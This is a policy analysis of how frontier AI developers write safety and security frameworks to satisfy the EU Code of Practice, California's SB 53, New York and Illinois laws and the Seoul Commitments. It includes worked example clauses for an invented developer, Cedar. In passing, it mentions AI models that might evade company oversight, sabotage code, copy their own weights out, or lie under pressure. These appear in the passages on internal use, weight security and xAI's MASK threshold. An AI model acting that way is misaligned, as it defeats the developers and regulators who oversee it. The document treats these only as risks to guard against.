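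OpenAI also calls its approach exploratory, but its published framework has no tiers for manipulation. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories and says it is still developing a way to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing before release. The argument has some merit, because the damage from an influence operation depends heavily on how many accounts the operators control and whom they reach, and a laboratory test cannot measure either.

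Developers can test for manipulation before release, though. Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments in which researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign each person to a conversation with a model or to a comparison group without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. In some conversations, the researchers explicitly steer the model towards manipulation. The company measures how well the manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

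The EU Code requires both evaluations and monitoring, along with measurable tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's published framework lacks the measurable tiers, but it is a public summary of the framework the company keeps for the EU, so the full version may contain them.

Anthropic's announcement does not mention manipulation, and its June 2026 proposal for federal legislation also left it out. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four categories as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and AI that automates its own development. Because Anthropic has signed the EU Code, the framework it gives the AI Office must cover manipulation, even though a company may reasonably leave it out of a proposal about catastrophic risks in the United States.

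Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind names a systemic risk beyond the four that the EU Code requires. Both say they look for others, and the Code allows a signatory to conclude that there are none. But the signatory must keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment, and the AI Office can ask to see why the signatory rejected a candidate such as harm to public mental health.

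## What the document must contain to satisfy every law

California's SB 53 provides the most convenient checklist of what a framework must contain. It lists ten topics, which New York and Illinois repeat almost word for word. The EU Code also lists a framework's contents in Measure 1.1, but many related duties appear elsewhere in its safety chapter.

The lists of required topics overlap more than the standards for addressing them. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU Code, by contrast, often specifies what an adequate process includes. A company could therefore cover all ten of California's topics and still fall well short of the EU Code.

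### What the Seoul Commitments contain

The Seoul Commitments are older than any of these lists and much shorter. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs, in which companies promise to:

- assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I);
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples (II);
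- explain how safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights, will keep risks within the thresholds (III);
- set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all (IV);
- keep improving their methods (V);
- assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources (VI);
- tell the public how they are carrying out these promises, and share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments (VII);
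- explain how outsiders take part, if at all, in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it (VIII).

The framework does not have to include the current best practices that the companies affirmed in a separate list, such as testing by outside red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave) and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images.

The Seoul Commitments include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. This goes further than the state laws, which require a company to explain how it decides but do not require it to stop. However, nobody can enforce the promise, and some signatories may not have written a framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers with the EU Code, lists no framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai joined the Seoul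 Commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai.

### The ten topics side by side

Each row below starts with a topic from SB 53.

| Topic in the three state laws | EU Code | Seoul Commitments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Using national and international standards and industry best practice | The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which means beyond best practice (Commitment 1) | Take emerging best practice and international standards into account (V) | Different depth |
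| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Measurable tiers and a justified test of acceptable risk, with a safety margin (Measures 1.1 and 4.1) | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples (II) | Different depth |
| 3. Safeguards based on the assessments | Safeguards needed at each tier (Measures 1.1 and 5.1) | How safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds (III) | Same duty |
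| 4. Reviewing assessments and safeguards before deployment or extensive internal use | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2) | Do not proceed if risks would exceed the thresholds (IV) | Different depth |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Independent external evaluators, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5) | Consider external evaluations as appropriate, and explain outsiders' role (I and VIII) | Different depth |
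| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new report | A process for updating and approving the framework (Measures 1.1 and 1.3), and triggers for updating model reports (Measure 7.6) | Publish changes of approach, with reasons | Same duty |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | A goal that names the expected attackers, and a long list of measures (Measures 6.1 and 6.2, Appendix 4) | Robust security controls (III) | Different depth |
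| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Track, investigate and report serious incidents (Commitment 9) | No direct counterpart | Same duty, except in Seoul |
| 9. Internal governance | Who is responsible for what (Measures 1.1 and 8.1) | Roles, responsibilities and resources (VI) | Same duty |
| 10. Risks from internal use | Covered by the general rules on "use", with no separate topic | Not mentioned | Separate topic in the state laws only |

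### The same duty in different words

Governance is the easiest topic to cover for every law with a single text. The EU Code divides responsibility for risk into four roles: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A company could write that a board committee oversees the process, its head of research manages the risks, its chief risk officer monitors them, and its internal auditors report to the board on whether the process works. If the chief risk officer does not also run research or product development, this arrangement largely matches the one the Code presumes sufficient. It also covers California's ninth topic and the Seoul promise on roles, as long as the company gives these people enough staff, money and computing power.

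A framework that lists the protections a model needs at each tier meets the safeguard requirements in all the texts, although the EU Code also requires those protections to withstand deliberate attack. For example, a filter on questions about pathogens should still work when a user disguises the question.

The EU Code is less clear about whether the framework must cover incident response. Measure 1.1 does not mention incidents, but it requires a high-level description of the company's measures for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, interprets this phrase as covering the Code's Commitments 2 to 6, which leaves out incident reporting in Commitment 9. But the glossary in Zacherl's copy of the Code also includes the "governance mitigations" in Commitments 7 to 10. The broader reading is probably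 safer and adds little work, because the state laws require a passage on incidents anyway. METR's template also includes one.

### The same duty at different depth

A shared document has to meet New York's standard on every topic, because New York requires a description "in detail". Gluck suggests that the difference between California's "approaches" and New York's "handles" may not matter in practice, though "handles" could signal that New York expects more about operations. Her quotation omits "in detail", which matters more than the choice of verb. A company that writes "we use external experts where appropriate" has described an approach, but not in detail.

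**Standards.** California requires the developer to explain how it uses standards and accepted best practice. The EU Code sets a higher bar than best practice, requiring the framework to reflect the forefront of research, governance and technology. A company can partly connect the two duties by treating the Code as one of the standards it follows. METR's template does this by citing California's first topic where it states the aim of meeting or exceeding the Code. A company could also use international risk management standards, but Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety frameworks and standards*, found that company frameworks agree with these standards in some areas and diverge in others.

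**Acceptable risk.** To satisfy California's law, a developer could write that it considers a model dangerous if the model substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon, and explain how it tests for this. The EU Code requires a measurable risk tier. In a cyberattack example from an August 2025 version of METR's template, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer needs security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must also check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking functions. A developer whose model already reaches this tier would have to add a higher one.

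The signatory must then justify why its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks together, at an acceptable level. The tiers must also leave a safety margin. Suppose a company considers the risk unacceptable if a model doubles novices' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks. If its tests might underestimate the success rate with the model by a quarter, the company should act when the measured rate reaches 1.5 times the rate without the model. The state laws require neither the justification nor the margin. The Seoul Commitments come closer, since they require reasons for the thresholds and examples of intolerable situations.

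**The decision to proceed.** California requires only a description of how the company decides whether to proceed. A signatory in Europe may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it finds that they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. A shared document must include the European rule, which California could then enforce.

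**External evaluation.** SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. It does not explicitly require the developer to use any, so a developer might comply by explaining why it relies on its own staff. The EU Code requires evaluations by qualified outsiders who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

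The evaluators also need adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most risks. A company that gives outside evaluators only three days with the finished product could honestly describe that practice in California, but would struggle to justify it to the AI Office.

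### Duties that only some of the texts contain

The state laws treat internal use as a separate topic, which includes the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. For example, the company might write that a new model may not change the company's software unsupervised until tests have found no sign of sabotage. The EU Code defines "use" to include use by the signatory, so its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk also applies inside the company, but Measure 1.1 does not require a passage on internal use.

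California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to submit summaries of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule and notify the Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's text allows a different schedule only if the state office agrees, and the Illinois General Assembly's text also refers to the agency's agreement. A company that wants to report every six months should ask the New York office and the Illinois agency before it writes that schedule into a shared framework.

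One of the two elements that come only from the EU Code is a forecast of when the company will reach a higher tier. The company may give a range of dates and should state its assumptions. If the forecast is published in America and turns out to be wrong, it should not violate the state laws' ban on misleading statements as long as it was reasonable and made in good faith.

The other is a set of trigger points for quick tests between full assessments. METR's November 2025 template suggests running these tests whenever effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) doubles, after each stage of further training, and before a model gets new tools. The company has to justify its choice of trigger points, and the template leaves a blank for this.

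The Seoul Commitments include an unusual provision that companies should define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate. The EU Code has a related requirement that companies describe whether and how input from governments and other outsiders affects the decision to proceed. A company can address both in one paragraph on whom it consults, at what stage and with what effect.

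Illinois requires a yearly audit and machine-readable risk summaries in large developers' transparency reports, but neither requirement changes the list of topics the framework must cover.

### A worked clause on the security of model weights

Cedar, the invented developer with duties on both sides of the Atlantic, has to address all of these texts. For California, it could write:

> We encrypt unreleased model weights, limit access to staff who need it, and monitor our systems for unauthorised copying or changes by employees or outsiders.

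This would also work in Illinois, since SB 315 uses the same wording as SB 53. New York's version needs more detail:

> The head of security approves each person's access to unreleased model weights. We encrypt the weights in storage. Every day, our systems compare each stored copy with a signed record. They alert the security team if a copy has changed or if anyone moves one to an unapproved device. The team investigates every alert within 24 hours.

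The EU Code starts from the attackers. A signatory must set a security goal that covers outside groups, insiders and any other attackers it expects. The Code describes the outside groups as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company at the start. Insiders include the company's own AI models, which might try to copy themselves out. For the EU, Cedar could write:

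> We protect model weights against outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who have several months, €1 million and major attack infrastructure. We also protect them against insiders, including our own AI models. Before a model reaches Tier 3, we will protect its weights against better-funded groups too. We use the measures in Appendix 4 of the EU Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

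The Seoul Commitments require the company to link its security to its thresholds:

> If our security cannot keep the risk from stolen weights below our threshold, we will stop developing and deploying the model until it can.

A single clause for all of them might read:

> This clause applies to the weights of all EU-covered and US-covered models until we publish them for download or securely delete them. We design our security to prevent people and AI models from copying, transferring or changing weights without authorisation. Our goal is to withstand insiders, including our own models, and outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months, €1 million and major attack infrastructure. Before a model reaches Tier 3, we will extend this protection to better-funded groups. The head of security approves each person and program with access to the weights, and reviews all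 approvals every six months. We keep a register of every copy and encrypt copies in storage and in transit. Every day, our systems compare each stored copy with a signed record. They alert the security team if a copy has changed or if anyone moves one to an unapproved device. The team investigates every alert within 24 hours. If our security falls short of the goal for a model's tier, we will stop developing and deploying that model until we fix the problem. For EU-covered models, we also apply the other measures in Appendix 4 of the EU Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives.

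Unlike the California clause, the joint text includes named attackers, a register, six-monthly reviews and a promise to stop. SB 53 requires none of these, but Cedar would break its own published framework if its security team took 30 hours to investigate an alert, because the text sets a 24-hour limit. New York requires detail but not necessarily deadlines, so Cedar should include that limit only if it is confident of meeting it.

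The European clause needs a more explicit promise about changes to the weights because the state laws specifically mention unauthorised modification. The Code's security commitment lists unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, and its appendix includes a check for tampering with training data. An employee could secretly alter a model to obey hidden instructions without stealing anything, and encryption might not stop someone with legitimate access. The daily comparison is meant to detect such changes.

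With the joint text, Cedar also loses an exemption. The EU Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The state laws have no such exception, so the framework must describe how Cedar protects its frontier models' weights even if a freely downloadable model outperforms them. Cedar could restore the exemption for models that only the EU covers, but the document would then need another definition.

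The reference to Appendix 4 brings in many measures, including background checks, isolated environments for running models, and attempts by the company's own testers to break in. The framework does not need to list them all, because Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description, and the company explains the individual measures in its model report to the AI Office.

### Keeping the document up to date

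All three states require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statutes do not define "material". Correcting a spelling mistake is clearly not material and raising a danger threshold clearly is, but changing who approves access to weights could be argued either way.

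The EU Code also requires the company to assess its framework every 12 months, counted from the date it places a model on the market. The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or is no longer being followed. The Code gives three kinds of example: a significant change in how the company develops models, a serious incident or near miss, and a change in the risks themselves, such as a safeguard that has stopped working. California's sixth topic includes any criteria that trigger updates, so a company can copy these examples into the framework and satisfy both.

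The European assessment also covers more than the states' yearly review. The company has to consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, record any times it did not follow the framework, and plan how to prevent further lapses. A company that does all this every year will also have done the states' review. A company with several models should work from the earliest release date to avoid missing a European deadline.

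The Code has separate triggers for reassessing a model. A signatory must repeat its full risk assessment and update the model report if, for example, a new tool makes the model much more capable. It must normally do so at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A reassessment may not change the framework, but it can show that a tier or planned safeguard no longer makes sense.

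The EU Code requires a changelog with every update to the framework, however small, while the states require a justification only for material changes. A single log should therefore record everything. Suppose Cedar decides on Monday 1 March 2027 to review access to its weights every three months instead of every six:

| Entry | Example | Required by |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 4.1, approved 1 March 2027 | EU Code |
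| What changed | Access reviews every three months, previously every six | EU Code; the states require the full new text |
| Reason | An internal check found 14 accounts that no longer needed access | EU Code, states and Seoul Commitments |
| Material under state law? | Yes | Needed to apply the states' 30-day rule |
| Access given to the AI Office | 5 March (deadline 8 March) | EU Code, within five business days of approval |
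| New version and reason published | 10 March (deadline 31 March) | States, within 30 days; Seoul Commitments, with no fixed deadline |

The reason given for a change has to be the real one, and the same for every reader. If Cedar told the public that it had raised a threshold because of better science, but told the AI Office in its log that it had done so because a competitor had released a similar model, it might have made a misleading statement under the state laws.

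### How well existing documents fit

METR's template is the most direct test of whether one document can meet both EU and California requirements. METR based the August 2025 version mainly on the EU Code, and also on its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies. In November, after California had passed SB 53, METR published a new version that marks passages by the law they came from. The list of contents gained only two subjects: reports on the risks of internal use, which come from SB 53, and a changelog, which is a European requirement. This suggests that a document written for the EU needs only modest additions for California.

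The template is more useful as a guide to structure than to content. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either text and that its safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers. METR also says it does not consider the template state of the art, which the EU Code requires, so a company that only filled in the blanks would not satisfy the Code.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, compares what leading developers already did or promised with the safety measures in the Code's third draft. It lists separately the measures for which the researchers found fewer than three relevant quotes. That list is a useful starting point for finding European requirements with little precedent in company policy. But a matching quote shows only that a company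 has addressed a topic, and a drafter has to check each measure against the final Code.

Assessments of quality were much less encouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A low score does not mean a framework breaks the law, since none of the laws uses these criteria. The paper's criticism of vague commitments is more relevant to compliance, because vague wording might satisfy California's law but would be hard to defend under New York's "in detail" requirement or the EU's requirement for measurable tiers.

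Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) compared companies' practices with the EU Code more directly and judged them to be below its standard. They found that companies still lacked independent oversight, transparent analysis of how harm could occur, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. Both assessments date from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so they do not cover the frameworks that companies have since written for the new laws. But most of the weaknesses they found are in areas where the EU Code requires more than the state laws do, so a company that starts from an older policy will probably have to do most of its rewriting there.

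## How developers arrange their compliance documents

Cedar's clause on model weights satisfies several laws at once, but the company still has to decide how many documents to write. If it published a voluntary safety policy before the laws existed, it must also choose whether to turn that policy into the legal document or keep the two separate. OpenAI and Anthropic keep them separate, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each publish a single framework.

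### Four possible arrangements

Cedar could organise its documents in any of these ways:

- One global document. Cedar publishes a single framework that applies everywhere. It contains the promises the laws require and any others Cedar chooses to make.
- A compliance framework beside a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers the legal duties, while the voluntary policy sets out Cedar's own view of good practice.
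- A common core with regional annexes. The core covers thresholds, safeguards, security and governance. A European annex adds the forecasts and trigger points that only the EU Code requires, and an American annex covers the risks of internal use.
- A separate document for each law. Cedar writes one for the AI Office and one each for California, New York and Illinois.

The three state laws list the same ten topics, so separate documents for each state would mostly repeat one another. A company that wanted separate documents would do better to write one for Europe and one for the United States.

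The arrangements differ in how much work a small change causes. Suppose Cedar starts reviewing access to its weights every three months instead of every six. With a single document, or a core with annexes, it edits one passage. If a compliance framework and a voluntary policy both mention the reviews, it edits two. With four legal documents and a voluntary policy, it edits five. Any two of those five could contradict each other, so Cedar's lawyers would have ten pairs to check.

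None of the five developers has published a core document with annexes or a full set of separate documents. METR's template, which marks passages by the law they came from, could easily become a core document with annexes.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's 20-page Frontier Governance Framework is both the framework that California requires the company to publish and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that it keeps for the EU. Its status as a summary implies that a fuller EU text exists. OpenAI also has a separate voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' policies in November 2025, when the Preparedness Framework was at version 2, dated 15 April 2025.

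OpenAI (2026) announced the new document on 28 May. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal obligations.

OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping both the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. It uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law, and wants it to advance the science of managing severe risks. The Preparedness Framework may therefore define catastrophic risk differently, and it does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP would fall outside the Frontier Governance Framework unless the European Commission designated it, but OpenAI could still apply the Preparedness Framework to it.

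However, OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, refers readers to an appendix of its voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, for more detail on how the company governs deployment. A regulator who wants to know how OpenAI decides on a release therefore has to read both. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, it would change the deployment procedure its legal document relies on without editing the legal document. It is unclear whether the state laws would require the company to log and justify that change.

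The Frontier Governance Framework also assigns the legal duties to different companies in the group. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the EU Code. Its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The AI Office therefore has a European company to deal with. But the document does not explain what happens if the Irish board and the American leadership disagree about whether a model's risks are acceptable.

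Both companies also take part in changing the document. Several safety, security and legal executives and the company's Safety Advisory Group can propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the Irish board. OpenAI then publishes the changes and its reasons in a changelog within 30 days, the same deadline as in the state laws.

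OpenAI promises to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, counting from the dates California's law and the EU Code took effect. The EU Code's deadline runs from the date a model goes on the market, so OpenAI has to make sure its own schedule never produces a later one.

A document written for two legal systems has to explain how some of their terms correspond. OpenAI explains, for example, that its "Safety and Security Model Report" is what California calls a transparency report. A few promises, such as drafting a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework, apply only under the EU Code.

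#### Whether OpenAI wrote it for three states

OpenAI writes that its Frontier Governance Framework meets the baseline requirements of various frontier AI laws, "including" California's law and the EU Code, and it names no others. The text therefore does not fully support the claim that OpenAI wrote the document for three American states. Illinois's governor had not yet signed SB 315 when OpenAI published the document in May, and New York's duties do not start until January 2027.

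The word "including" leaves room for OpenAI to use the same document in New York and Illinois later, and the identical state definitions make this practical. But the section on responsibility would need to mention those two states' laws, because it makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible only for California's.

New York's requirement for detail is a bigger obstacle. The section on outside experts has three sentences, which say only that OpenAI "may" ask for experts' input, that this may include independent evaluations, and that the company may also rely on published research. California might accept this as a description of the company's approach, but it would be a weak answer to New York's law.

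### Anthropic

Anthropic separated its documents five months before OpenAI did, publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the document would serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. In a later post about that policy, Anthropic also listed New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code among the rules it addresses through public documents, including the compliance framework.

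Anthropic's description of the compliance framework has changed since then. The list of risks in the December announcement left out harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the EU Code requires developers to cover. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of pages about its safety practices last updated on 23 July 2026, does list harmful manipulation. The company may have extended the framework to cover this risk, although the December list may have been incomplete. The hub gives the framework's publication date as December 2025 and gives no version number.

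In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. The company will use separate documents where the law requires something more or different.

One difference between Anthropic's voluntary policy and SB 53 is the meaning of "catastrophic risk". The policy generally uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. An attack that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53 but would fall far short of the policy's examples. Anthropic therefore addresses the statutory definition in its compliance documents.

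Anthropic's compliance framework and its voluntary policy each cover risks that the other leaves out, at least as the hub describes them. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research in key fields, including AI itself. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and manipulation, none of which has its own threshold in the voluntary policy.

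#### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy two months after separating the documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

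If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that it would not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security that could withstand well-funded and well-staffed groups. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more types of use, identify the most worrying threats, and share policy recommendations with governments.

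Anthropic calls this a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so relying on it requires trusting the company. He expects the policy to influence Anthropic's actions somewhat, and counts the regular risk reports and the published safety roadmap among its most important commitments. But he sees little in it that would force the company to do something it did not already think right.

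Since the rewrite, Anthropic's voluntary policy has probably been less strict than its duty in Europe on one point, so a voluntary policy may not always go further than the law. Under the EU Code, which Anthropic has signed, a company may proceed only if it has determined that its own model's risks are acceptable.

In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. But the law covers only commitments in the framework a company publishes to comply with it. It did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing a central promise from its other document two months later, though the company did so openly and explained why.

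### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers each use one document everywhere but refer to the laws in very different ways. The table includes OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison.

| Developer | Arrangement | Documents and dates | Laws named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance framework beside a voluntary policy | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026; Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | California's SB 53 and the EU Code, in the compliance framework |
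| Anthropic | Compliance framework beside a voluntary policy | Frontier Compliance Framework, 19 December 2025; Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", in the company's description of the compliance framework |
| Google DeepMind | One global document | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None in the sections on scope, governance and updates |
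| Meta | One global document | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2, 8 April 2026 | None in the sections on scope and governance |
| xAI | One global document | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June 2026 | The EU AI Act and the EU Code |

Google DeepMind presents its framework as a set of protocols for severe risks, not as a response to any law, but several parts match legal duties. The company reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. The EU Code requires the same. Version 3.1 also added a section on governance, a topic that every regulator lists.

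That section is very general. Google DeepMind writes that it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels of the organisation, but does not name the people or committees that hold them. The GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. Meta is more specific. Its Chief AI Officer oversees risk assessment and mitigation, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries them out.

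Meta tied an earlier version of its framework to the Seoul Commitments, the pledge that prompted the first one, but has since moved away from them. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April. The new framework's scope and governance sections mention only "evolving regulatory requirements", but the influence of California's SB 53 is easy to see. Meta promises to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and, as appropriate, to send summaries to the relevant authorities. It also promises to publish a report with each closed or open release of a frontier model, and to protect employees who report dangers to public health or safety from catastrophic risk. SB 53 has provisions on all three subjects.

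Meta's three main risk areas are chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta has not signed the EU Code, so the Code does not oblige it to include manipulation, but the state laws also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

#### How xAI's document changed

xAI's framework shows how difficult it can be to keep one document suitable for every law. In July 2025, Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that the company would sign that part of the EU Code. The company nevertheless wrote its December framework around California's law. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with that law and quoted the law's definition of catastrophic risk in full.

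The December version also set two numerical thresholds for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The second threshold was lenient, but outsiders could at least compare a published result with it.

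Six months later, xAI (2026) replaced this with a document that follows the EU Code's steps for identifying, analysing and accepting systemic risk. It covers all four of the EU's required risks, including manipulation, which the December version did not treat as a separate category. xAI also promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable.

The new document does not name California's law or include either of the numerical tests. It refers to "risk tiers" without defining them, even though the EU Code requires measurable ones. The company may define them in the full version for the AI Office.

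The new version also has no separate passage on the risks of internal use, which all three state laws list as a topic. To comply with SB 53, a company has to cover all ten topics, but it does not have to name the law. Replacing the California text with European text probably made the document better suited to the AI Office and less complete for California.

The company has been called SpaceXAI since July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The framework still uses the old name, so it will need at least a small update.

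### Cost and consistency

A single document takes the least work to write and approve. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider California's law and the AI Act together, which makes sense because the same tests and safeguards support compliance with both. A company that wrote a separate document for each law would need its security team to describe the same controls several times, and the descriptions would gradually diverge.

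Using a single document saves less work than it appears to, because someone still has to check it against every law after each revision. xAI's experience suggests that a rewrite for one regulator can remove material that another requires. A core document with a separate annex for each jurisdiction makes this less likely, because a lawyer can revise the European annex without changing the American one.

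A company with both a voluntary policy and a compliance framework has a different consistency problem. The two documents define terms differently on purpose, so the company cannot simply copy passages between them. Suppose Cedar's voluntary policy defines catastrophic risk as a threat to civilisation and states that its new model poses a "very low catastrophic risk". The same sentence in its compliance framework would mean that the model is very unlikely to contribute to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is a much stronger claim. Cedar would need different evidence for each claim, and its staff would have to know which meaning applied each time they used the phrase.

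Consistency across companies in the same group also matters. OpenAI uses one document for two legal entities, so both have to accept every material update. Separate documents would let the European and American businesses approve their own changes faster. But the businesses would still share the models, the weights and most of the safeguards, so one could easily promise something that only the other could deliver.

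### Freedom to change the voluntary policy

Anthropic has used the freedom that separation gives it by revising its voluntary policy four times in 19 weeks after the February rewrite. Not all of these changes weakened the policy, according to Anthropic's version history. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee it, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. In May, it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match the threat more closely.

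A large developer can revise its California framework as often as it likes if it publishes and justifies each material change. Anthropic already publishes a new version and an explanation when it changes its voluntary policy, so using that policy as its California framework would have added little work to each revision.

The greater advantage concerns broken promises. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days past the three-month deadline, and some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations to six months.

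No authority could penalise a developer for missing a deadline it had set itself in a voluntary policy. If a large developer made the same promise in its California framework today, finishing three days late could break the law, so a cautious lawyer would recommend a longer deadline or none at all. Probably the best argument for keeping voluntary commitments in a separate document is that a company can experiment with exact and ambitious promises without being liable for each one.

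Critics can object that a promise is worth less when nobody can enforce it. Anthropic, for example, can point out that its employees can anonymously report violations of its voluntary policy and that outsiders review its risk reports. These measures make the policy harder to ignore, but they do not prevent the company from changing it.

SB 53 also limits this freedom, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers statements outside the compliance framework. Cedar could safely revise the plans in its voluntary policy as long as the policy accurately described its current practices. If the policy described a safeguard that Cedar had never built, the Attorney General might have a case.

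It is harder to tell whether combining everything in one document discourages ambitious promises. xAI removed the numerical tests from its public framework after SB 53 made such frameworks enforceable, as one would expect if it feared liability. But xAI was also reorganising the document around the EU Code, and the new version does not explain the removal. OpenAI's compliance framework often uses phrases such as "may" and "where appropriate", but companies used cautious language in voluntary policies too.

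### Knowing which promises bind

The boundary between what a company must do and what it intends to do can be unclear even when it describes them in separate documents. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together" describe its practices, and it relies on the voluntary one for details of its governance. An Attorney General could argue that a passage in the voluntary framework becomes part of the California framework when that framework refers to it. OpenAI could reply that the reference only offers background. The state laws do not settle the question.

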